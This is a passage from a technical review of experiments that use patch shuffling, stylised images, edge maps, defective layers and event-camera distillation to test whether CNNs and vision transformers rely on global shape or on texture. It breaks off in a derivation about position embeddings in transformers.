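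Every score in the table is lower on Tiny ImageNet than on Caltech at the same grid size, which fits the low resolution of Tiny ImageNet's images. A 64-pixel photograph is often too blurred to show fur or feathers. A single patch then gives less information about what is in the image, so even a network that relies mainly on local features must also use the surrounding patches.

### How much of the loss comes from lower accuracy

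Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images, and a less accurate network might lose more under any disturbance. The underfitted control helps test this explanation. Its accuracy on Caltech is 69.04%, closest to the 69.75% of the adversarially trained network with an ℓ2 limit of 8. At k = 2, the control keeps 75.59% of its correct answers, while the adversarially trained network keeps 63.36%. At k = 4, the figures are 33.41% and 22.19%. Lower accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't fully explain the adversarially trained network's larger losses.

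But the control, which had no adversarial training, also loses a lot on Caltech. Compared with the normal network, it accounts for 9.2 of the 21.4 points lost at k = 2 and 18.1 of the 29.3 points lost at k = 4, or more than half of the apparent effect of adversarial training at the finer grid. On Tiny ImageNet, it accounts for only 1.3 points at k = 4. The mildest adversarial training, with a limit of 1/255, gives slightly better Caltech scores than the control at both grids, but that network is also ten points more accurate on intact images.

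One-step training at strength 8 on Tiny ImageNet serves as another, unplanned control because it failed to make the network robust. Zhang and Zhu report that the network classified only 0.01% of images correctly under a PGD attack, no better than the normal network. When images were shuffled at k = 2, it kept 57.42% of its correct answers, close to the underfitted network's 59.22%. The network trained with repeated steps at 8/255, which was more robust, kept only 41.08%. Adversarial training therefore seems to cause the large loss under shuffling only when it makes the network more robust.

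### Three architectures on the same images

Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet are small, and all of these networks had the same design. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. For each design, they compared a standard network with one they trained against PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 3.

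Conditional accuracy tends to give the weaker network an easier selection of images, so Chen and colleagues used only the validation images that both networks in a pair classified correctly: 17,693 for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50. Both networks therefore started at 100% on identical images. The table averages the shuffled scores over k = 2, 4 and 8, which Chen and colleagues show separately only in a bar chart. The cue-conflict row gives the share of answers that followed the shape, among answers that matched either cue.

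| | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, robust | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intact images | 56.52 | 39.83 | 69.78 | 43.57 | 76.13 | 57.90 |
| Shuffled | 34.59 | 16.92 | 49.74 | 31.15 | 58.04 | 34.46 |
| Cue conflict, shape | 26.39 | 65.32 | 25.08 | 65.56 | 22.20 | 70.36 |
| Stylised | 6.31 | 9.11 | 13.74 | 12.54 | 10.68 | 15.62 |
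| Black and white | 20.08 | 35.25 | 43.48 | 44.55 | 16.96 | 53.89 |
| Silhouettes | 7.72 | 9.30 | 10.17 | 24.12 | 3.95 | 22.30 |

On shuffled images, the standard networks' average scores were 1.6 to 2.04 times those of their robust counterparts. The averages include k = 8, where Zhang and Zhu found little difference, so the gap may well be larger at coarser grids.

Chen and colleagues conclude that robust networks rely heavily on shape, and the other rows mostly support this. In the cue-conflict test, adversarial training raised the share of shape answers from about a quarter to about two thirds. All three robust networks did better on silhouettes, where a correct answer meant naming any ImageNet class within the right one of 16 broad categories. Two also did better on stylised images, while the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse. But no robust network recognised a quarter of the silhouettes,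 although each had recognised all the original photographs. A network can therefore prefer shape when cues conflict and still fail to recognise most objects by their outlines.

Testing both networks on the same images removes the difference in image selection, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of lower accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of all images correctly, and the robust one 57.90%. Even on the images that both classified correctly, the robust network was probably closer to an error in many cases, so a smaller disturbance could change its classification. Chen and colleagues had no underfitted control to measure this effect.

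Scores on shuffled images are also hard to compare across architectures. The standard AlexNet and the robust ResNet-50 scored almost the same, 34.59% and 34.46%, but AlexNet followed shape in 26% of the cue conflicts and ResNet-50 in 70%. The match is only rough because the two scores come from different sets of images. If anything, AlexNet's images should have been easier, since they were limited to those a weak network got right. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports something similar for a wider range of networks. Most did well on patch-shuffled images, but some families, including Inception and VGG, did badly. The study rejected shuffling as a way of isolating texture because the results depended so strongly on architecture. A drop in accuracy is therefore easier to interpret when the two networks share a design, as they do within each of Chen and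 colleagues' pairs.

### Are robust networks fragile in general?

The stylised and black-and-white results count against the explanation that robust networks do badly on shuffled images simply because they do badly on any unusual image. So does a test in which Zhang and Zhu pushed the pixel values of Caltech images towards pure black or white, which removes much of the surface pattern and sharpens the edges. At the most extreme setting, the normal network kept 20.03% of its correct answers, the underfitted one 23.08% and the network trained at 8/255 51.91%.

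The robust networks also have severe weaknesses that have little to do with layout. Chen and colleagues tested both sets of networks on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The robust ResNet-50 did better than the standard one on images damaged by JPEG compression (86.60% to 82.71%) and on pixelated images (83.83% to 71.14%). But it correctly classified only 3.72% of foggy images, compared with 64.46% for the standard network, and 3.40% of low-contrast images, compared with 61.50%.

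An adversarially trained network can lose nearly all of its accuracy in fog, which lowers the contrast of an object but leaves its parts in place. A large loss under patch shuffling is therefore not enough to show that the broken layout is the cause. A study must also show that shuffling does not harm these networks in the way that fog does.

### The false edges

Shuffling also adds straight edges where unrelated patches meet. Zhang and Zhu mapped the pixels to which networks are most sensitive, and found that the maps for robust networks are sparse and concentrate on contours, while those for normal networks are noisier. A network that relies on contours might easily mistake the edge between two patches for a contour.

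Neither Zhang and Zhu nor Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the seams directly, for example by drawing grid lines on an unshuffled image. The indirect evidence is mixed. Pixelation and JPEG compression both produce small false blocks, and the robust ResNet-50 classifies these images more accurately than the standard one. Results on nearly black-and-white images suggest that sharp edges in general are also harmless. But pixelation makes many short, faint edges, whereas shuffling makes a few long and often strong ones. A k = 2 shuffle produces only two seams, one vertical and one horizontal, yet the Caltech network trained at 8/255 already loses 42% of its correct answers. Two seams seem unlikely to do so much damage on their own, but without the grid-line control, their contribution is unknown.

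### Low frequencies

A preference for coarse detail is harder to separate from a preference for shape. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns carry gradual changes across large areas, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high-frequency patterns carry fine detail. Zhang and Zhu removed the high frequencies from Caltech images and found that an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers, compared with 15.8% for the normal one. When they removed the low frequencies instead, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the normal one 16.5%. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) also found a bias towards low frequencies and low resolution in an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3.

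Zhang and Zhu regard this as support for their view, since people often associate texture with high frequencies and shape with low ones. The association is loose, because an object's outline is usually sharp and so contains high frequencies as well as low ones. A blurred patch of green at the bottom of a picture is also a low-frequency feature, but it has no particular shape.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found a way to give a network a preference for particular frequencies without adversarial training. They calculate how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, convert the result into frequencies, and find the proportion P_m of the total response that falls in each frequency band m. To make a network favour low frequencies, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

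L = L_ordinary + λ Σ_{m > N/6} P_m

where N is the width of the image in pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this discourages responses to any pattern that repeats more than about five times across the image. Other versions of the penalty favour middle or high frequencies, or spread the response evenly over all of them.

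They then shuffled the test images at k = 2 and k = 3 for several versions of ResNet-50. They report plain accuracy, so the relative accuracies below are their figures for shuffled images divided by their figures for intact images.

| Training, CIFAR-10 | Intact (%) | k = 2 (%) | k = 3 (%) | Relative, k = 2 | Relative, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 66.5 | 45.8 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
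| Random noise added | 94.5 | 62.9 | 44.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| High frequencies favoured | 93.5 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Middle frequencies favoured | 90.6 | 46.8 | 33.1 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Low frequencies favoured | 87.1 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| All frequencies equally | 87.9 | 46.8 | 32.6 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit of 1 | 81.6 | 45.2 | 35.0 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The network that favours low frequencies loses about as much accuracy under shuffling as the adversarially trained one, and slightly more in relative terms, so a preference for low frequencies is enough to produce a loss of this size. Krishnamachari and colleagues interpret both losses as signs that the networks rely on global structure. At coarse scales this is close to true by definition, because a wave that repeats fewer than k times across the image cannot complete a cycle within one patch, so shuffling breaks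 it up. But the network would lose accuracy this way whether the broad pattern it used was an animal's body or the sky behind it.

The network that favours middle frequencies should respond little to low ones, yet it loses nearly as much accuracy as the low-frequency network. On CIFAR-100 it loses more, with a relative accuracy at k = 2 of 0.34, compared with 0.37 for the low-frequency network, 0.32 for the adversarially trained one and 0.52 for the standard one. Standard CIFAR networks respond most to high frequencies, and the networks with large losses all respond less to fine detail than the standard one does. Shuffling preserves the fine detail inside each patch, so their losses may be due at least as much to the local evidence they no longer use as to any global structure they have learned to use.

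These networks also help test whether general fragility explains the loss under shuffling. On 25 ImageNet classes, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network scored 13.7% in fog, the standard one 44.6%, and the low-frequency ones between 43.5% and 46.7%, depending on the strength of the penalty. If the same holds for small images, a network can be sensitive to shuffling without being unusually sensitive to fog. The failure in fog would then be a separate side effect of adversarial training, and general fragility would be a poor explanation for the loss under shuffling.

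### Simpler units inside the robust networks

If robust networks had learned to recognise whole shapes, one might expect to find more units inside them that respond to whole objects. Chen and colleagues found fewer. They used Network Dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active with hand-drawn outlines of about 1,400 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Each unit takes the label of the concept whose outlines it matches best. (A unit here means a whole activation map, which applies the same detector at every position.)

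Adversarial training gave GoogLeNet 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors and 13 cat detectors and gained 40 sky detectors. Its units also responded to fewer concepts, an average of 22.43 rather than 26.07. The learned filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet became smoother, which helps to block pixel-level noise, but ResNet-50's were slightly rougher on average by the same measure.

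Chen and colleagues measured what each unit contributes by switching it off and counting how many answers to the cue-conflict images changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture unit disrupted nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it disrupted about as many texture answers as shape answers. A unit labelled "texture" can thus help a network recognise shapes, for instance by detecting a stripe that forms part of an edge.

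These findings don't refute the claim about shape, because a network can combine simple units into a large arrangement in its later layers. A ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, whose photographs carry random artistic textures, also has fewer object detectors, yet it follows shape in 81% of cue conflicts. But networks that rely on broad areas of colour would also be expected to have more colour and sky detectors, and Network Dissection cannot show whether a network relies on shape or on these areas of colour.

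### Edge drawings and more recent tests

Edge drawings can separate shape from low frequencies, because they keep an object's contours as thin lines and discard the broad areas of light, dark and colour. A network that recognises shape should do relatively well on them, and one that depends on low frequencies should do badly.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, ran such a test on nine versions of ResNet-34, including one they had trained adversarially on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In the cue-conflict test, this network had the strongest preference for shape of all nine, 57.2% compared with 21.2% for the ordinary network. But it scored lower than the ordinary network on edge drawings (4.43% against 10.83%), black-and-white images (29.78% against 41.39%) and sketches (21.27% against 23.70%). Both networks scored about 3.3% on silhouettes.

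Part of the gap comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on intact photographs, 66.02% compared with 73.90% for the standard network. Dividing each network's scores by its accuracy on photographs removes the deficit on sketches, but not on edge drawings or black-and-white images. The black-and-white result contradicts that of Chen and colleagues, whose robust ResNet-50 did far better than the standard one. The two studies converted the images differently and used different standard networks. Kihara and colleagues trained their standard network with random distortions and blanked-out rectangles, which they left out of the adversarial training. Some of the advantage that Chen and colleagues found may therefore be due to a weak standard network.

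Kihara and colleagues also repeated the patch-shuffling test on all nine networks. They plot the adversarially trained network's accuracy at each grid size but do not discuss it, focusing on networks that learned from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. Comparing it with their ordinary network would need care, because that network was trained on images with blanked-out rectangles, which may have prepared it for damaged images.

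*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared how networks group images internally, though it did not shuffle patches. The adversarially trained network, like the ordinary one, grouped images mainly by the scene in which an object appeared, whereas networks trained on images that imitate the development of human sight grouped them by the object's abstract shape. The adversarially trained network's preference for shape in cue conflicts was also well below the human range. Each result comes from a single training run, but a network that relied on broad areas of colour and brightness would be expected to group images by scene, because those areas often belong to the background.

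## Networks trained to ignore texture

Adversarial training weakens a network's response to fine texture only as a side effect of protecting it against attacks. Other researchers have targeted texture directly, by removing it from the training images or by damaging the layers that detect it. If a network that cannot use texture must rely on global structure instead, these networks should lose more accuracy under patch shuffling than ordinary ones. Most of them do, but in the latest study, a network trained on images with misleading textures lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary one.

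### Painted photographs and edge maps

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting the ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings. Two photographs of dogs might be repainted in different styles, so texture no longer helps to identify the class. The main contours stay roughly where they were.

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) converted photographs into edge maps. They ran each photograph through a network that detects contours, then made every pixel black or white depending on the strength of the contour there. This removed colour, shading and most of the texture.

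Five copies of ResNet-18 were trained on 20 ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs. One learned from ordinary photographs only. The other four spent 75 passes on altered images alone, then another 75 on a mixture of ordinary and altered images with the first layer frozen. Three of these four used one kind of altered image throughout, either stylised photographs, edge maps, or edge maps repainted in the style of a painting. The fourth used edge maps in the first stage and stylised and ordinary photographs in the second. All five networks reached about 87% accuracy on intact photographs, so differences in general accuracy cannot explain differences under shuffling.

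Mummadi and colleagues also altered the "style" of photographs inside the network. Style-transfer research had found that the mean and spread of each activation map capture much of an image's style. Their method, style randomisation, replaces both with random numbers during training:

X̂ = σ̂ · (X − μ) / σ + μ̂

X is an activation map, μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. The replacements σ̂ and μ̂ are random numbers, with σ̂ between 0.1 and 1 and μ̂ between −1 and 1. An older method, style blending, mixes the statistics of different training images instead.

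The mean and spread of a feature map do not depend on where its high values lie, so shuffling an image's patches barely changes them, apart from damage at the seams. Style randomisation makes these statistics unreliable as evidence, so the network learns not to use them.

### Accuracy on shuffled photographs

The table gives accuracy at k = 4, in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for the 598 photographs that all the networks classified correctly when intact, and the second is for all 1,000.

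| Training images | No change of style inside the network | Style blending | Style randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.22 / 57.8 | 51.34 / 44.9 | 41.97 / 36.0 |
| Stylised | 38.46 / 33.1 | 36.96 / 32.2 | 34.95 / 29.8 |
| Edge maps | 34.11 / 28.3 | 33.95 / 28.4 | 28.43 / 23.4 |

Style randomisation alone lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on shuffled images by 25 points, nearly as much as training on stylised images did. In the cue-conflict test, the ordinary network named the shape's class for 63 of 400 pictures. It did so for 86 with style randomisation, and for 144 when trained on stylised images instead. Networks with similar accuracy on shuffled images can therefore differ widely in how often they classify by shape.

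Mummadi and colleagues then compared all five kinds of training, with style randomisation switched on throughout. The shared set here contains 644 photographs.

| Training images | k = 2, shared | k = 4, shared | k = 8, shared | k = 2, all | k = 4, all | k = 8, all | Shape answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.57 | 41.93 | 31.21 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 86 |
| Stylised | 75.78 | 35.56 | 18.48 | 63.5 | 29.8 | 17.6 | 156 |
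| Edge maps | 73.29 | 28.42 | 11.18 | 61.8 | 23.4 | 9.8 | 193 |
| Stylised edge maps | 66.77 | 28.73 | 12.89 | 57.0 | 23.7 | 10.0 | 224 |
| Edge maps, then stylised | 71.12 | 23.76 | 10.25 | 59.0 | 20.1 | 9.1 | 234 |

They interpret the falling accuracy and the rising number of shape answers as signs of the same change. The overall trend fits this interpretation and holds on both the full test set and the shared photographs.

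The edge-map network trails the ordinary one by 5 points at k = 2, 14 at k = 4 and 20 at k = 8. Zhang and Zhu's adversarially trained networks showed the opposite pattern, with a large gap at k = 2 and almost none at k = 8. The edge-map network's larger gap at finer grids suggests that it relies on pieces of contour a few dozen pixels long rather than on an object's whole outline.

Other versions of the experiment provide better evidence of long-range structure. With 200 classes, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 78.6% at k = 2, the stylised one 61.7%, and the one trained on edge maps and then stylised images 54.3%. With ResNet-50 and 20 classes, the ordinary network scored 88.8% at k = 2 and the edge-map network 72.5%.

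For 100 of the cue-conflict pictures, the texture also belonged to one of the 20 classes, so a network could choose the texture's class as its answer. The stylised ResNet-18 did so on only 2 of these pictures, the edge-map network on 15 and the ordinary network on 20. The stylised network therefore ignored texture the most, yet it withstood shuffling better than the edge-map network at every grid size. If ignoring texture made a network depend on layout, the stylised network should have withstood shuffling less well than the edge-map network.

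### Shape bias and damaged images

Mummadi and colleagues ran these experiments to find out why training on stylised images makes networks more robust to noise, blur, frost and other damage. The usual explanation was that the networks had learned to use shape. The researchers tested this by measuring each network's mean accuracy over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

| Training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Mean accuracy on damaged images (%) |
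|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 64.69 |
| Stylised | 34 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.01 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps, then stylised | 62 | 71.55 |
| Stylised edges blended with the photograph | 22 | 78.96 |

The edge-map network followed shape four times as often as the ordinary one but was slightly less robust. The most robust network, trained on images that each averaged a photograph with its stylised edge map, followed shape on only 22 of the 100 pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

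The shuffling results for ResNet-50 support this conclusion. On shuffled images at k = 4, the network trained on blended images scored 66.4% and the stylised one 46.0%, but they scored almost the same on damaged images, at 78.1% and 78.2%. The ordinary network scored highest on shuffled images, at 74.1%, but only 58.0% on damaged ones. The accuracy a network loses under shuffling is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle noise or frost.

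### Networks with dead units

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, left the training images alone and changed the network. They took the idea from cameras with dead pixels, whose pictures people can still recognise. In a defective layer, some units output zero whatever the input:

z = M · f(w ∗ x + b)

The expression f(w ∗ x + b) is an ordinary convolutional layer, with input x, weights w, bias b and a non-linear function f. M is a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each unit. Before training, Luo and colleagues set each entry to one with probability p and to zero otherwise, then kept it fixed. Dropout also switches off random units, but it picks new ones at every training step and restores them all for testing.

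With p = 0.1, about nine tenths of the units in the affected layers are dead. These are the layers nearest the input, which detect fine local patterns. A working unit has mostly dead neighbours, so the layers above receive only scattered samples of a texture. Luo and colleagues argue that the network must then rely on other evidence, such as shape.

They tested five designs on ImageNet and scored each pair of networks on images that both classified correctly when intact. The last two columns give accuracy on the stylised versions of those images. All figures are percentages.

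| Design | Standard, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Defective, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Stylised, standard | Stylised, defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.53 | 84.36 | 20.08 | 96.32 | 56.91 | 9.04 | 15.33 | 20.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.80 | 87.34 | 18.00 | 98.30 | 65.87 | 9.23 | 15.12 | 21.16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.55 | 85.87 | 18.78 | 92.23 | 47.82 | 7.52 | 15.53 | 19.09 |
| SENet-18 | 98.88 | 75.57 | 14.61 | 92.39 | 46.94 | 7.07 | 15.83 | 18.79 |
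| VGG-19 | 99.10 | 81.58 | 15.45 | 97.98 | 71.85 | 11.00 | 6.17 | 13.98 |

As Luo and colleagues had predicted, the defective networks did worse on shuffled images and better on stylised ones in all five designs. But at k = 2 the defective ResNet-18 recognised 96% of the images, 3 points below the standard one. The gap widened to 27 points at k = 4, where each patch is a quarter of the image's width. The standard networks' scores at k = 2 are very high for a task with 1,000 classes. ResNet-50's average over the three grids is 68%, compared with 58% in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which selected images in a similar way. Some other part of the procedure probably differed, so the differences between the standard and defective versions of each design are more reliable than the absolute scores.

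The designs that gained most on stylised images generally lost least under shuffling, and the two orders are nearly reversed. If both tests measured a shift towards shape, the designs with the largest gains should also have had the largest losses. VGG-19 gained the most on stylised images (8 points) and lost the least at k = 4 (10 points). DenseNet-121 gained fewer than 4 points on stylised images and lost 38 at k = 4. Five designs are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but there is no sign that the two measures rise together.

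The design of the defective layers may also explain part of the loss. An ordinary convolutional layer has the same detectors at every position, so it processes a dog's ear in the same way wherever it appears. In a defective layer, the pattern of dead units varies by position. If shuffling moves the ear from the top left to the bottom right, a different set of working detectors processes it, and the network may process it less well even if it does not use the ear's position relative to the head.

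Disabling whole channels, so that each detector works either everywhere in the image or nowhere, would remove this problem. Luo and colleagues built such a network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but they report only its accuracy on intact images and under adversarial attack. Testing it on shuffled images would help separate the effects of position and lost texture.

### A rendered dog

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a website where users change a three-dimensional scene and see how a network's answers change. It offers an ordinary Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, and a version trained further on Stylized-ImageNet. Users can remove the texture from a model of a dog, turn it into a silhouette, or shuffle patches of the rendered picture.

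The ordinary network still predicted a dog breed when the image was split into 49 shuffled patches (k = 7). Sietzen and colleagues report that the stylised version was more sensitive to shuffling, which they take as a further indication that it relies less on texture. The stylised version also recognised the dog without its texture, while the ordinary one did not.

This result agrees with those of Mummadi and colleagues and extends them to another design and to networks with 1,000 classes. But it is an observation of a single rendered scene, with no accuracy figures. The criterion is also easy to meet, because 90 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

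### Learning shape from an event camera

In 2026, Kihara and colleagues tried to teach networks to use shape by training them on recordings from an event camera. This type of camera records only changes in brightness, so a moving contour produces a strong signal while a plain, still surface produces none. The recordings came from N-ImageNet, whose makers displayed the ImageNet photographs on a monitor and recorded them with an event camera.

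Kihara and colleagues used distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Their teacher was a ResNet-34 that had learned from the recordings. The student was another ResNet-34 that saw only the original colour photographs, so they could give it tests that do not exist for event cameras. They trained it to minimise

L = (1 − α) · L_label + α · T² · L_teacher

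L_label is the usual penalty for giving the correct class too little probability. L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities for a photograph are from the teacher's probabilities for the matching recording. T, set to 3, evens out both sets of probabilities so that the teacher's second- and third-ranked classes also count. The main student had α = 0.2, and another, with α = 1, learned from the teacher alone. Even with α = 0.2, the factor T² gives L_teacher a weight of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for L_label.

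They compared nine versions of ResNet-34 under patch shuffling and patch rotation, which turns each patch without moving it:

- an ordinary network
- the two event-trained students
- three students whose teachers had learned from colour, greyscale or black-and-white images
- an adversarially trained network
- a network trained with random noise
- a network trained on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together

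As the grid became finer, the event-trained students lost accuracy more steeply than the ordinary network under both manipulations. The same happened with four other designs. The event-trained students were also less accurate on intact images, at 69.7% and 53.5% compared with 73.9% for the ordinary network. But the student of the black-and-white teacher started at 64.8% and fell less steeply than the event-trained ones, so lower starting accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

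Kihara and colleagues present the nine curves as plots, but they give numerical results for an ordinary network and an event-trained student that they retrained with a longer, more modern recipe. The grid setting of 4 presumably means k = 4.

| | Intact (%) | Shuffled (%) | Rotated (%) | Relative, shuffled | Relative, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.92 | 53.82 | 46.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
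| Event-trained | 70.80 | 37.48 | 31.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

They regard the steeper fall under shuffling as direct evidence that the event-trained network relies on large-scale shape. The rotation results suggest a narrower interpretation. Rotating each patch in place preserves the coarse arrangement of the parts but breaks the contours that run from one patch into the next. Under both rotation and shuffling, the event-trained student's relative accuracy is roughly three quarters of the ordinary network's. Much of its weakness may therefore come from something the two manipulations share, such as broken contours or false edges at the seams.

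Kihara and colleagues' results on damaged images also suggest that broken contours reduce the event-trained student's accuracy. The student did relatively well when JPEG compression removed fine texture, but it kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary network under severe pixelation, which makes edges jagged.

The network trained partly on Stylized-ImageNet had clearly learned to use shape by two measures, but this did not make it more sensitive to shuffling. It followed shape in 42.8% of cue conflicts, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary network and 37.5% for the main event-trained student. It also recognised 25.8% of edge drawings, the most of the nine networks, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network. Its curves for both shuffling and rotation still resembled the ordinary network's.

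### Why the Stylized-ImageNet results differ

The results for networks trained on stylised images vary even within Mummadi and colleagues' paper. The table gives accuracy at k = 4 for each group of networks, measured only on the photographs that the group classified correctly before shuffling.

| Design | Classes | Style randomisation | Ordinary (%) | Stylised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | No | 67.22 | 38.46 |
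| ResNet-18 | 20 | Yes | 41.93 | 35.56 |
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 20 | Not stated | 72.9 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | Not stated | 74.1 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 200 | Not stated | 45.7 | 17.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 20 | Yes | 27.5 | 20.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | Yes | 37.9 | 42.5 |

The DenseNet-121 trained on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on shuffled images, at both k = 2 and k = 4. Yet it classified 154 of the 400 cue-conflict pictures by shape, compared with 55 for the ordinary network. So even before the 2026 study, there was a case where training on stylised images strengthened the preference for shape without increasing the loss under shuffling.

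Kihara and colleagues plotted plain accuracy, but that cannot explain why they found so little difference. Their stylised and ordinary networks were within two points of each other on intact photographs, and in Mummadi and colleagues' experiments the gap appears on the full test set as well as on the shared photographs. Grid size doesn't explain it either, because Kihara and colleagues tested a range of sizes and found similar curves throughout. Network depth is an unlikely cause, since ResNet-34 lies between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and both of those had gaps of more than 25 points in experiments that either did not use style randomisation or were reported without mention of it.

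The training schedule is a more plausible explanation. Mummadi and colleagues trained on stylised images alone for the first 75 passes, then froze the first layer because this strengthened the preference for shape. Sietzen and colleagues further trained an ordinary network on stylised images. Kihara and colleagues mixed equal numbers of stylised images and photographs throughout training, so texture was always useful for half of the images.

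They also blanked out random rectangles in the training images of both the ordinary and the stylised network, which could have made both more tolerant of shuffling and so narrowed the gap between them. The conflict over Stylized-ImageNet therefore seems real, and probably reflects how the researchers used the stylised images. No one has confirmed this by changing only the schedule or only the blanked-out rectangles.

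### Contours that fit inside a patch

Style transfer changes an image's whole surface but doesn't remove all the local structure. A painted dog still has an eye, an ear and the curve of a muzzle. Brushstrokes may hide the smallest details, so a network trained on such images probably has to use somewhat larger pieces. But those pieces can still fit inside a patch of 56 or 112 pixels, and shuffling then leaves them mostly intact. Edge maps also contain many short contours. Baker and colleagues' black silhouettes had no texture, yet VGG-19 still recognised most of them after their parts were rearranged.

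A network trained on both kinds of image may still use texture. In the cue-conflict test, where texture is misleading, it can recognise a cat with elephant skin by its shape. It can also use fur to recognise a cat in a shuffled photograph, which keeps the correct texture.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that a network can come to prefer shape without learning new detectors. They froze all the convolutional weights of the ordinary ResNet-18 and used stylised images to train only the numbers that scale and shift each activation map after normalisation. The network then named the shape in 130 of the 400 cue-conflict pictures, up from 63. This was close to the 144 named by the network trained on stylised images from the beginning. They conclude that ordinary networks already compute features related to shape but give them little weight. Some of these features may cover only a small part of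 the image, so giving them more weight would not necessarily make the network depend on the arrangement of distant parts.

A network that ignores texture may lose more accuracy under shuffling even if it gets no more evidence from layout than a network that uses texture. Suppose a network needs five units of evidence to recognise a dog, and gets four from the fur, three from short contours and three from the layout. Shuffling removes the evidence from the layout and leaves seven units, which is enough. A second network ignores the fur but is otherwise the same, so it has six units for the intact photograph and only three after shuffling, which is too few.

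## Vision transformers and the role of position information

Each activation in a CNN has a position on a map that matches the image, so the architecture itself encodes the spatial layout. A vision transformer processes an image as a list of square patches and receives the position of each patch as separate information. Researchers can remove or change the positions without changing the pixels. They can therefore study the loss of layout separately from damage to local features, which is hard in a CNN because shuffling patches causes both at once.

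### Tokens, attention and position embeddings

A standard vision transformer divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels on a side. A linear layer turns the 768 pixel values in each square into a vector called a token. (Papers often call these squares "patches" too, which invites confusion with the patches that a researcher shuffles.)

The tokens exchange information through self-attention, which Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, set out step by step. In its simplest form, a layer does the following:

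1. It computes three vectors from every token x: a query q(x), a key h(x) and a value v(x).
2. For each pair of tokens i and j, it multiplies the query of i with the key of j. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way.
3. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1 for each token i:

w(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(q(xᵢ) · h(xⱼ) / √d) / Σᵣ exp(q(xᵢ) · h(xᵣ) / √d)

4. It gives token i a new vector, the weighted sum of all the values:

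zᵢ = Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) v(xⱼ)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The layer then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process. At the end, the network scores the classes using either the average of all the tokens or an extra "class token", which by then contains information from the others.

These formulas contain no positions. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) calls this undesirable for images, because the arrangement of an image carries meaning. Networks usually address this by adding a position embedding, a vector pᵢ, to the token at each of the 196 positions. Some designs use fixed wave patterns for these vectors, and others learn them during training. Jelassi and colleagues show that learned embeddings start random but become similar for nearby positions, so training on photographs is enough for the network to learn which positions are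 neighbours.

### Shuffling whole tokens

Suppose a transformer has no position embeddings, and a shuffle moves whole tokens, so that position i now holds the token that used to be at π(i). The new output at position i is

z′ᵢ = Σⱼ w(x_π(i), x_π(j)) v(x_π(j)) = Σₘ w(x_π(i), xₘ) v(xₘ) = z_π(i)

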